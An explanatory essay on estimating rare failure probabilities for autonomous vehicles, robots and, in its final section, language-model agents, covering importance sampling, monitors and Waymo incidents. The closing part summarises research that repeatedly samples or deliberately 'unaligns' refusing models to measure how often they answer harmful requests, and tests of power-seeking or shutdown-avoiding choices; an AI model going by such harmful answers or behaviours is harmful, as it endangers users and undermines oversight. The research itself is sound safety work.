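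The guarantee assumes that the tester knows the disturbance model, that extreme disturbances are as rare as under a normal distribution or a similar one, and that stronger disturbances are never safer than weaker ones. The last assumption can fail in an ordinary robot. Its software might reject a distance reading that is wrong by 60 centimetres as implausible and stop the robot, but accept one that is wrong by 50 centimetres and let the robot hit a pedestrian. After one safe run at 60 centimetres, the tester would count all smaller errors as safe, including the fatal ones, and the supposed upper bound would be too low.

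Another kind of guarantee holds for a fixed number of runs, without assuming that the errors average out into a normal distribution. Let V be the variance of a single run's weighted result, divided by the square of the failure probability. By a standard inequality, the estimate is within a fraction ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

$$n=\frac{V}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

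In the example with overestimates alone, V is 5.09, so 10,180 runs are enough to put the estimate within 10 per cent of the true failure probability with 95 per cent confidence. But this holds only if V is the true variance, and the tester usually calculates V from her sample. When the robot can also fail by underestimating, the true V is about 4 × 10¹⁸, while her sample still gives about 5. Defensive importance sampling, which draws half of the runs from the original disturbance model, puts a known limit on V. But the limit is so high that a guarantee based on it needs about twice as many runs as one based on plain sampling.

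### Long runs and many disturbances

The tester may know every kind of failure and still get a poor estimate if each run has many disturbances. The factors in a run's weight multiply, and a run in the F-16 test has 1,200 disturbances. Suppose that 1,000 of these have no effect on whether the aircraft crashes, but the proposal spreads each of them 10 per cent more widely than the disturbance model does. If the disturbances are independent and normal, this harmless-looking change multiplies the average squared weight of a crash by

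$$\left(\frac{1.1^2}{\sqrt{2\times1.1^2-1}}\right)^{1000}\approx 4.4\times10^6$$

The tester then needs about four million times as many runs for the same precision. In most experiments she draws only tiny weights and misses the few enormous ones that would correct the average, so her estimate is usually too low. Engineers call this weight degeneracy. If one run supplies most of the total weight, the estimate is suspect, but evenly spread weights don't prove that it is accurate, as the one-sided sampler showed.

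The method of Corso, Kim and colleagues gave estimates that averaged only about a tenth of the true probability for both aircraft systems, although it had done well on the rod in that team's own experiments. Delecki and colleagues attribute the poor results to a large variance. The length of the run cannot be the only cause, because the method did better on the crossing, which has 500 random inputs, than on the mid-air encounter, which has 40.

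Delecki and colleagues reduce the problem by first training their proposal to match the disturbance model, so that the search starts with nearly equal weights. They then train it on a set of runs that they gradually move towards failure. On the F-16, the proposal learned to distort the aircraft's roll angle measurement just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre. Its average error was 9 per cent with 1,200 random inputs, which shows that importance sampling can be accurate even with many disturbances. They give no guarantee that it will work as well on another system.

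Splitting avoids the product of weights, but its copies may stay too similar to one another. Arief and colleagues knew of no proof of splitting's efficiency that accounts for how testers vary the copies. Sinha and colleagues prove a limit on the error of neural bridge sampling, but it holds only as the number of runs becomes very large, and only if the copies have changed enough to be almost independent of their originals. A tester can't be sure that either condition holds for the number of runs she can carry out.

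### When the disturbance model is wrong

All of these methods take the disturbance model as given. If the model is wrong, more runs only give a more precise wrong answer.

In the earlier example, the robot hits one child and one adult per million trips, and the model assumes that a child runs out on one trip in 10,000. If a child actually runs out on one trip in 1,000, the robot hits ten children per million trips instead of one, and total collisions rise from two to eleven. The tenfold error in the assumed rate therefore makes the true collision probability 5.5 times the reported one.

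In general, if an event is k times as frequent as the model assumes, and a share s of the reported failure probability comes from runs with that event, the true probability is the reported one multiplied by

$$1+(k-1)s$$

| Share of reported failures that involve the event | Event ten times as frequent as assumed | Event a tenth as frequent as assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 times the reported probability | 0.1 times |
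| 50% | 5.5 times | 0.55 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 0.91 times |
| 1% | 1.09 times | 0.99 times |

If a failure requires two independent events and the model underestimates the probability of each by a factor of ten, its estimate of the failure probability is 100 times too low.

Small mistakes about the spread of an error can matter just as much. If the standard deviation of the robot's distance error is 11 centimetres instead of 10, the chance of overestimating the distance by more than 45 centimetres rises roughly sixfold, from 3.4 to about 21 in a million. The shape of the distribution matters too. Suppose one reading in 10,000 comes through a wet lens, and its error has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. These readings add nearly 7 failures per million, which triples the original 3.4. An engineer who fitted the model to a thousand recorded readings would probably not have seen any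 wet-lens readings.

Moss and colleagues say that their failure probability for the runway detector depends largely on the chosen model of angles and distances, and they recommend learning that model from flight data. Norden and colleagues warn that their estimate is biased if the traffic model is wrong. Sinha and colleagues say that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could make people overconfident in a system.

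Warner and colleagues tried to avoid needing an accurate model. They chose a distribution to represent the largest sensor errors that a safety requirement would allow, rather than measuring the truck's actual errors. They argued that a sensor meeting the requirement should be at least as safe as the modelled one. This is sensible if the sensor's errors differ from the model only in size.

Their noise model, however, draws the error at each time step independently, but a badly aligned sensor may place a car too far to the left for several seconds. Under the model, ten consecutive errors of more than one standard deviation to the left have a probability of about one in 100 million. If the error persists from step to step, the probability could be as high as one in six. A sensor could therefore meet the limit on the size of its errors and still produce dangerous sequences far more often than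 the model does.

Importance sampling makes it easy to find out how much such assumptions matter. If the tester has stored her runs, she can multiply the weight of every run with a child by ten and recalculate the failure probability without running new simulations. If she doesn't know how often children run out but is confident it is between one trip in 10,000 and one in 1,000, she can report the worst case, eleven in a million. Sinha and colleagues mention a more general version, which calculates the highest failure probability over a whole set of disturbance models. Its guarantee holds only if the real world lies in that set.

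Comparing two versions of the software is often more reliable than estimating either one's failure probability, because both estimates share any error in the disturbance model. If both versions hit only children and the new one hits half as many, the new one is safer however often children run out. But the comparison can mislead when the versions fail in different situations. For example, the old version might hit 1 child and 0.2 cyclists per million simulated trips, while the new one hits 0.2 children and 1.2 cyclists. The old version appears safer, with 1.2 collisions against 1.4. If children run out ten times as often as the model assumes, the totals become 10.2 and 3.2, and the new version is much safer.

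### When the simulator is wrong

Even with a correct disturbance model, a simulated failure probability can be wrong if the simulated vehicle or its surroundings respond differently from the real ones. The error might be large for OpenPilot, whose simulated failure rate corresponds to one dangerous event every 1,250 miles. By 2019, cars with OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, which at that rate would have included about 8,000 such events. But Norden and colleagues remark on the lack of publicly discussed incidents.

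The two figures are compatible because real drivers supervise OpenPilot and can take over, and a near miss may never become public. Most of the real cars had radar, which CARLA could not simulate, and every simulated run had five other vehicles nearby. These differences also mean that the simulated rate can't be read as a rate of crashes on the road.

Testers sometimes change the system to make it run in a simulator. OpenPilot's components normally exchange messages as soon as they are ready, so the order of their steps varies. Norden and colleagues forced the control components to run in a fixed order to make their runs repeatable. A timing error like the one that stopped the Remote Agent might then never appear, and it would be missing from the estimated failure probability.

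The hill-climbing car shows that a formal proof has the same weakness. Researchers had proved that its controller would reach the required score from every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the controller failed about 16 times in a million.

### Checking the simulation against the road

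Road data can check parts of the calculation long before they can check the final failure probability. About a million trips should include about 100 cases of a child running out, which is enough for the company to measure how often this happens. It can collect these data with a remotely driven robot before anyone has to trust the autonomous software, if children behave the same way around remotely driven and autonomous robots.

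The company can then stage the encounter with a dummy on a closed track and count how often the autonomous robot hits it. If the robot hits the dummy about once in a hundred attempts, 10,000 attempts give a collision rate with a typical error of 10 per cent. Multiplying this rate by the measured rate of encounters gives the rate of collisions with children, with a typical error of about 14 per cent. The calculation assumes that the dummy moves like a real child and that difficult encounters are as common in the staged tests as in real use.

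For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative set of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the network's answers with those it gave in simulation. A disagreement would reveal a fault in the simulator, but agreement would be less informative about the dangerous approaches, which the pilots would have to leave out. Norden and colleagues used a model of drivers' behaviour that earlier researchers had checked against recordings of motorway traffic, but such recordings contain few of the manoeuvres that cause crashes.

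Norden and colleagues still call real-world testing the gold standard, and think it works best for confirming evidence from simulation. The delivery robot's company would publish the predicted rates of near misses and sudden stops before the first trip, then compare them with what happens on the street. If the robot stops suddenly five times as often as predicted, the company can find out within days and has reason to distrust the predicted collision rate too. If the rates agree, the simulator is probably right about common encounters, but the comparison cannot show how often an event happens if nobody thought to include it in the simulation.

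## Whether abnormal situations can be anticipated

Suppose two workers carry a large mirror across the pavement in front of a delivery robot. The robot's camera picks up a reflection of empty pavement, so the robot drives on and hits the mirror and the worker behind it. If the company's simulator contains pedestrians, vans and rain but no mirrors, it will never produce this collision, however many times the tester runs it.

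Rare-event methods don't help with such cases. A tester can make a child run out 5,000 times as often because the disturbance model already gives that event a probability, and she can use it to correct the count. The model gives a worker carrying a mirror past a probability of zero. Even if she adds mirrors to the simulator, every collision with one has a weight of zero until somebody estimates how often this happens. Splitting can't produce the event either, because it only copies and varies runs that the simulator can produce.

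The true failure probability therefore has two parts:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=(1-u)\,P_{\text{model}}+u\,h$$

Here u is the share of trips that include a situation missing from the model, h is the chance that such a trip ends in a collision, and P_model is the failure probability on all other trips. If the model gives a known event the wrong frequency, P_model is distorted. The tester can correct this error by reweighting her runs, but those runs contain no information about u or h.

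### Unknown unknowns

Leahy and colleagues call the missing situations "unknown unknowns", meaning things that designers neither anticipated nor understood. They expect such situations particularly when a system works in a setting it was not designed for, when its surroundings change over time, or when the system itself changes its surroundings. A designer has to rely on her expectations of what might happen in these situations.

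She also has to specify what the robot should do when those expectations fail. A rule such as "behave reasonably in unfamiliar situations" is too vague to test. Leahy and colleagues add that engineers have some tools for specifying desirable behaviour, but have done less work on what a system should do when it is no longer possible. If the robot's motor fails halfway across a road, for example, every option is bad, and she has to rank them in the requirement.

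Almost by definition, nobody can model an unknown situation. This doesn't make autonomous systems impossible to verify, because the importance of unmodelled situations depends on how often a robot meets them and how often it then stops safely. If it meets one only once in a billion trips, or nearly always stops safely when it does, they hardly matter.

### What more data can reveal

An optimist could argue that few situations stay unknown for long, because some driver has already met nearly all of them, often with a camera running. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turn ordinary dashcam videos into scenes for a driving simulator. They observe that uploaded videos cover more cities and unusual situations than any public dataset for autonomous vehicles. From videos of roadworks, they reconstructed 4,244 scenes in 17 American cities, about 35 hours of driving.

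They then tested several planners, the programs that choose a car's path, on 2,201 of these scenes. The simulator gave each planner the exact positions of everything around it, so perception errors could not explain a poor result. The best planner, which combined learning with a rule-based safety mechanism, scored 57.5 out of 100. A planner based on rules alone scored 53, and three that relied on learning alone scored between 18 and 33. The planners often failed to make the lane changes the roadworks required.

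The videos exposed a serious weakness, but Ghosh and colleagues chose roadworks because they already knew that commercial driverless cars had trouble there. The videos therefore supplied thousands of variations on a known situation. The filter may also have removed some of the strangest scenes, because it replays the human driver's route in the simulator and keeps a scene only if the route scores above 90. A set of difficult scenes from a test fleet scored 85 on the same check, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that a low score doesn't make a scene invalid. Anyone using this method to look for unknown situations would need to examine the rejected scenes.

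Companies organise what they learn in scenario databases. An entry might be "pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van", with the range of walking speeds, the distance to the van, the lighting and how often the encounter occurs. Standard formats such as OpenSCENARIO let different simulators use the same description.

A coverage measure gives the share of the database that the tests have included. Suppose the robot's database has 2,000 scenario types and the tester has tried 1,900 of them, or 95 per cent. If the other 100 make up 30 per cent of the robot's encounters, her tests cover only 70 per cent of those encounters. Neither figure includes the mirror, because it isn't in the database. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) makes this point about coverage in general. A tester of ordinary software can report what share of the code her tests ran, but nobody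 has a complete list of the scenarios an autonomous system may face, so it is unclear what total to divide by when calculating coverage.

### Estimating what the log has missed

Statisticians can estimate the total probability of the missing types without knowing what they are, using the number of types that appear exactly once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, developing an idea Alan Turing had during their wartime codebreaking.

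Suppose that the company has logged a million scenarios and that 200 types appear exactly once. Take one scenario out of the log and ask whether its type appears anywhere else. For 200 of the million scenarios the answer is no, so each of those would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. The next scenario should therefore be new with a probability of about

$$\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{200}{1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{2}{10{,}000}$$

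where N is the number of logged scenarios and N₁ the number of types seen once. To see why this works, let type i have probability pᵢ. The expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by N, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{N}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

Each term is the probability that none of N − 1 scenarios belongs to type i and the next one does, so the sum is the probability that a new scenario belongs to an unseen type. If another 100 types appear exactly twice in the log, the estimate has a typical error of about 10 per cent.

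The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes the company as providing more than half a million trips a week. At a rate of two in 10,000, a fleet of that size would at first meet about 100 scenarios of unlisted types every week, even if each trip contained just one scenario.

More data reduces the unseen share, but perhaps slowly. If the log grows a hundredfold and the number of types seen once grows tenfold, to 2,000, the unseen share falls only tenfold, to 2 in 100,000. Whether it falls this slowly depends on how many very rare types exist.

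The estimate also doesn't measure severity. Suppose each trip contains one scenario and the robot's failure probability in known situations is one in a million per trip. If one unfamiliar situation in 100 ends in a collision, the unseen types add two collisions per million trips, twice as many as all the known types combined. If only one in 10,000 does, they add 0.02 per million, which is negligible. Nobody can measure this proportion by counting types, and the known types are a poor guide to it because engineers have already prepared the robot for them.

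Changing conditions are also a problem, because the calculation assumes that future scenarios come from the same mixture as the logged ones. A log of summer trips can't be used to estimate how many new types of scenario the robot will meet in the first snow. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, that the environments of autonomous systems will evolve and may change abruptly.

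Even in a stable city, some events affect every trip at once. Suppose a general power cut happens on one day in 1,000 and the company logged its million scenarios over 300 days. The log then has a 74 per cent chance of containing no power cut. Over the long run, one scenario in 1,000 would take place during a power cut, which is five times the estimated share of all unseen types together. The method assumes a million independent observations, but for events like this the log contains only 300.

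### Traffic lights without power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and people filmed Waymo's driverless taxis stopping at crossings. Some stopped in the middle, and other cars had to swerve round them.

Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

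In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., with no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual number and the replies slowed, so some cars waited at dark signals. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96 per cent of them, and staff or others had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it doesn't show how many cars the dark signals held up.

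A simple queue shows how such a delay can appear suddenly. Suppose 40 remote agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, the cars hardly wait. At 100, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request waits seven and a half minutes. Every car still behaves as it did in testing. A simulator with one car and an agent who answers promptly would never show the delay, even if it contained thousands of dark signals.

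Power cuts, dark signals and remote requests were all familiar to the company, although the filing calls the event "a novel challenge". The company had foreseen the problem for one car but not for hundreds at once. The waiting taxis also added to the congestion, which fits Leahy and colleagues' warning about systems that change their own surroundings. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked others, and that a company may find such a jam hard to clear if it treats each vehicle as independent.

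Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Both should help in the next power cut, but they may not if some other event, such as a false fire alarm across a district, makes every car request advice at once.

### School buses and flooded roads

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began to investigate Waymo after one of its taxis in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said a software fault could cause a car to drive on after slowing or stopping for a bus. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and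 said it believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers.

The violations continued, and *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

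In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The investigators have not yet published a cause, but Waymo had clearly foreseen this type of situation, since its software had a response to school buses. In Austin, the software detected that it needed help, but the agent mistakenly let the car go.

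Flooded roads led to a similar failure in Texas. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove onto a flooded 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio, and the water carried it into a creek. NHTSA found that on faster roads the software might slow the car for standing water but still drive into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on 4 April.

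All of these situations were foreseeable. Learner drivers study them, and a scenario database would have listed them. The cars' software already had a response to dark signals, buses and standing water before things went wrong, so this judgement is not only hindsight. The incidents suggest that mishandled or overlooked combinations of familiar situations are a larger practical problem than situations nobody has thought of. However, this evidence comes from one company and is probably biased towards familiar situations, because a regulator can easily recognise that a car has broken the school-bus law, while a strange event may be recorded as an ordinary collision.

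### Narrowing the domain

Designers can avoid some situations by narrowing the operational design domain. Sifakis and Harel argue that restricting a vehicle to a mapped, fenced-off area greatly simplifies perception, because the area is more predictable and allows far fewer interactions. The operator can also install extra equipment there to help the vehicle perceive its surroundings.

Suppose that 150 of the 200 scenario types logged only once for the delivery robot occurred in rain or darkness, and that 600,000 of the million logged scenarios occurred in dry daylight. If the company runs the robot only in dry daylight, the unseen share falls to 50 in 600,000, or about 0.8 in 10,000, which is less than half the earlier figure. But this restriction excludes 40 per cent of the scenarios, and presumably a similar share of the company's deliveries.

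Waymo used this approach after the flood. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that the company tightened its weather limits and restricted access to places where flash floods might occur while it developed a permanent fix. Its San Antonio service was still suspended when the recall became public in May. A narrower domain can therefore protect people before engineers fix the software, as long as the company knows which condition to exclude.

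The company also has to notice when the system leaves its domain. A robot that sets out in sunshine may be caught in a shower ten minutes later, when it is too late to refuse the trip. In San Francisco, the taxis were on streets they normally served when conditions there changed. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that can distinguish a system outside its permitted conditions from one whose model of those conditions is wrong. They say current monitoring methods, including programs that flag inputs unlike the training data, are not designed to do this.

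Outsiders need to know these limits to judge them. California's utilities commission requires companies with full deployment permits to publish their operational design domains, and asked whether they should also publish later changes to those domains. Waymo said in its filing that this was unnecessary and that the state's motor-vehicle department already describes each company's domain on its website.

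### Checking the system while it runs

Safety engineers traditionally list the hazards at design time and build a way to detect, contain and recover from each one. Sifakis and Harel argue that this method doesn't scale to autonomous systems. They cite a list of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, in nine categories, and point out that engineers would need to analyse an enormous number of combinations. For hazards that are hard to predict, they describe a move from preventing failures at design time to catching them at run time.

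In their design, an untrusted system, such as a large neural network, normally controls the vehicle. A trusted monitor checks its output against a few essential properties. If the monitor detects a violation, a switch transfers control to a simpler trusted system, which provides a minimal service and keeps the vehicle safe. When the untrusted system has recovered, the switch transfers control back.

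This design is attractive because a monitor can react to a danger without identifying its cause. Suppose the delivery robot has an ultrasonic sensor and a small program that brakes for anything solid within 2 metres. It would brake for the mirror even if nobody had thought of mirrors. The engineers only have to list the ways a trip can end badly, which are far fewer than the possible causes. They can also keep the monitor and the fallback simple enough to prove correct, without having to prove anything about the neural network.

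Sifakis and Harel warn that the monitor must detect the danger while the trusted system still has time to act. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and needs 1 metre to brake. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to react, the robot stops within 1.45 metres, before it reaches the mirror. If the monitor needs a full second to rule out false echoes, the robot travels 2.5 metres before stopping, so a warning at 2 metres comes too late.

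A monitor can also miss a danger altogether, because designers choose which bad outcomes it checks for, and their list may be incomplete too. For example, a monitor that checks for solid objects will not detect an open manhole. An independent tester could measure this weakness by keeping 50 scenario types secret from the designers and trying them on the finished robot. If the monitor catches 45, its true success rate on similar types is probably between 78 and 97 per cent. The result would still depend on which scenarios the tester thought of, but it would be better evidence than results from tests the designers had prepared for.

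### When stopping is unsafe

In the Waymo incidents, the cars usually detected that something was unusual. They slowed for the water, stopped for the bus and sent queries about the dark signals, but then failed to respond correctly. Leahy and colleagues anticipated this difficulty with the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes. Detecting the fault doesn't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, drive only in less hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

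Stopping is the usual fallback. It works well for a small robot on a wide pavement but could be fatal on a level crossing. The designer might add a rule that the robot must leave a crossing before it stops, then more rules for when the far kerb is blocked or an ambulance is coming. Each rule makes the trusted system larger and harder to verify. A fallback that handled every case well would need the same judgement as the system it was meant to replace.

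A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may be dangerous when a whole fleet uses it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency routes after an earthquake, flood or fire. Vehicles can get stuck even without an emergency. In a smaller example from Sifakis and Harel, four vehicles arrive at a four-way stop together, each obeys the right-of-way rule, and all wait for each other indefinitely. A proof about one vehicle would not reveal the problem, so engineers have to check the fallback with many vehicles using it at once.

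Companies can learn from incidents and change the software, but each change can invalidate earlier evidence. Topcu and colleagues want the safety argument to adapt as the system's context changes. Leahy and colleagues go further and imagine a system that updates its own verification by running new simulations or tests, though they note that somebody would then have to verify the part that does this.

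Once a failure is known, engineers can at least measure whether a repair has worked. If Waymo staged 300 encounters with a stopped school bus and its cars waited correctly every time, engineers could use the zero-failure bound to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate in such encounters was below 1 per cent. The tests would have to include the remote agents, because an agent can give the wrong answer even when the car has stopped and sent the right query.

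## Whether the methods carry over to language-model agents

Vehicles and spacecraft act on the physical world, but an agent built on a language model acts mostly on other software. The model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes AI agents as models connected to tools and designed to act over many steps on their own. The tools are ordinary programs that let the model search the web, change files, run code or send messages. The model writes a request to a tool, receives the result as text, and writes its next request.

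Suppose a firm uses a language model to draft payments to its suppliers, and a clerk checks and sends each one. Later the firm lets the model send them itself. Like the delivery company that removed its remote operator, the firm now relies on software for the judgements the clerk used to make, such as what to do about an invoice that looks genuine but names a new bank account.

### Counting an agent's courses of action

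If the agent chooses among 20 actions at each step and a task takes 50 steps, the number of possible sequences is

$$20^{50}\approx 1.1\times10^{65}$$

The delivery robot had about 10³⁰ histories. The agent's figure is too low because a single action, such as sending a payment, can have any amount and any recipient. But it also counts many equivalent sequences separately, which makes it too high. For example, it rarely matters which of two invoices the agent reads first. As with other neural networks, a tester can't read the code to check which sequences are equivalent.

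A language-model agent operates largely in other people's live software. A supplier may redesign its website overnight, and an incoming email may contain text that misleads the model. The tester controls none of this and can't repeat a real payment to check whether the outcome is the same.

A popular service also performs far more tasks than a fleet of vehicles makes trips, so failures in operation can be counted quickly. At ten million tasks a day, a failure probability of one in a million means ten failures a day. Supporting a claim that the probability is below one in a million requires three million tasks without a failure, which would take about seven hours if somebody noticed every failure. But if the agent fails more often than that, its users will encounter the failures just as quickly.

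### What is easier than for a vehicle, and what is harder

Before it writes each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability that it writes a given text is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens. A tester who can read these probabilities for both the original model and an altered copy can calculate the exact weight that importance sampling needs, which is the text's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The probabilities of the tools' replies cancel in this ratio, as a simulator's physics does, provided the tools respond in the same way to both models.

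Someone testing a language-model agent can run the real model instead of a simulated one, as often as she likes. The Remote Agent's testers had to wait six hours for their spacecraft to turn. She can avoid such waits by saving the text so far and continuing from there, as long as she can restore the files and accounts the agent was using.

The harder part is knowing what the agent will face. If D(c) is the probability that a user sets task c, the failure probability is

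$$P_{\text{fail}}=\sum_c D(c)\,P(\text{failure}\mid c)$$

Engineers have no agreed model of D for language-model agents. They can record and replay traffic, but users keep finding new tasks for an agent. Some users also deliberately look for requests that defeat its safeguards, while few pedestrians look for weaknesses in a delivery robot.

Agents also lack a natural severity score like the distance to a pedestrian. An agent may be one command away from deleting a firm's accounts with no earlier sign of trouble. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ideal score would be the probability that the text so far eventually leads to failure. Calculating it means adding up the probabilities of all the possible continuations that end in failure. GPT-2 Small, an early and tiny language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even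 ten tokens allow about 10⁴⁷ continuations.

A collision is easy to recognise, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model. If that judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, and the model being tested fails once in 10,000 answers, it will appear to fail about eleven times in 10,000.

### Rare outputs of small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, took a first step with models of one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial ones. They fed the models random strings from eight distributions, including English words, Python code and hexadecimal digits, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in a billion and once in 100,000 inputs, according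 to a reference run of 4.3 billion inputs. For the rarest tokens, the reference run contains only about four cases, so the frequency calculated from it has a typical error of nearly 50 per cent.

Each method could call the model 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually produce no examples of the rare output. Two forms of importance sampling did best. The one that changed the probability of each input token separately worked better on the smaller models, while the one that allowed for combinations of tokens worked better on the larger ones.

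Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding a single example of the event. They split the model's internal activity into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them. With n samples of each part, this gives n² artificial samples, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536. The method did better than plain sampling but not importance sampling. They still think it is worth developing, because examples can be impossible to find. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen SHA-256 output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

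Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single token is an unrealistic failure, since a developer could filter it out. The failures that worry people probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) extends the work on internal activity with a method similar to multilevel splitting. Splitting is hard to apply to the text itself because text is discrete. A tester can't change a word slightly, as she can a simulated pedestrian's walking speed.

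### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how a test with a thousand requests could predict what happens with a hundred thousand. They first measure the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the risk often comes from the few largest.

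They found that the largest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. If Q(n) is the probability for the worst of n requests, then roughly

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where the tester estimates C and β from the ten worst requests in her test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore divides −ln Q by the same factor. In this made-up example, the factor is 1.5:

| Number of requests | The worst one succeeds about once in | Source |
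|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 attempts | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10,000 attempts | Measured |
| 10,000 | 460 attempts | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 60 attempts | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000 how often misuse would occur, in this case requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Of these forecasts, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of these tests, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all of the probabilities.

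Jones and colleagues also tested something closer to the behaviour of agents. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind a developer might give a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. The forecast for the worst instructions was wrong by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But, as they acknowledge, a model that picks the harmless option in a questionnaire may still act differently in the middle of a long task.

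Their forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so they don't solve the problem of the unknown D. The forecasts also cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale. If a service were tested on 1,000 requests and then received ten million a day, it would pass that limit in less than three hours.

### Importance sampling with an altered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's answers to the same request vary. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had answered 74 per cent of the requests harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 per cent. Llama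 looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when each request had few answers, but less safe after about 1,000.

To estimate these probabilities from fewer answers, they sampled from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then weighted the results to correct for the alteration. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. With plain sampling, 500 answers would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including a failure. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. The comparison is weak for the rarest failures, because the reference estimates used only 10,000 answers per request. If one answer in 10,000 is a failure, a sample of that size contains one failure on average, so the reference estimate has a typical error of 100 per cent.

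Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be far off for a user who words the request differently.

The altered copy in that study relied on examples of the unwanted behaviour, which are hard to obtain when the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid needing such examples by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in small steps. Each step increases a score that tends to rise as the behaviour becomes more likely, and a penalty keeps the altered model close to the original. The program strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, the tester draws fresh outputs from the altered model and applies the importance weights to them as usual.

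The paper gives a formula for what makes an altered model good. If a share r of its outputs contain the event, the squared relative error from N outputs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right)$$

Here χ² measures how far the altered model distorts the relative probabilities of the different ways the event can happen. If half of the outputs contain the event and χ² is zero, 100 outputs give a typical error of 10 per cent. If χ² is 99, the tester needs 19,900 outputs for the same error, even though half of them still contain the event. She can't measure χ² reliably, because the outputs that would show it to be large are ones the altered model rarely produces.

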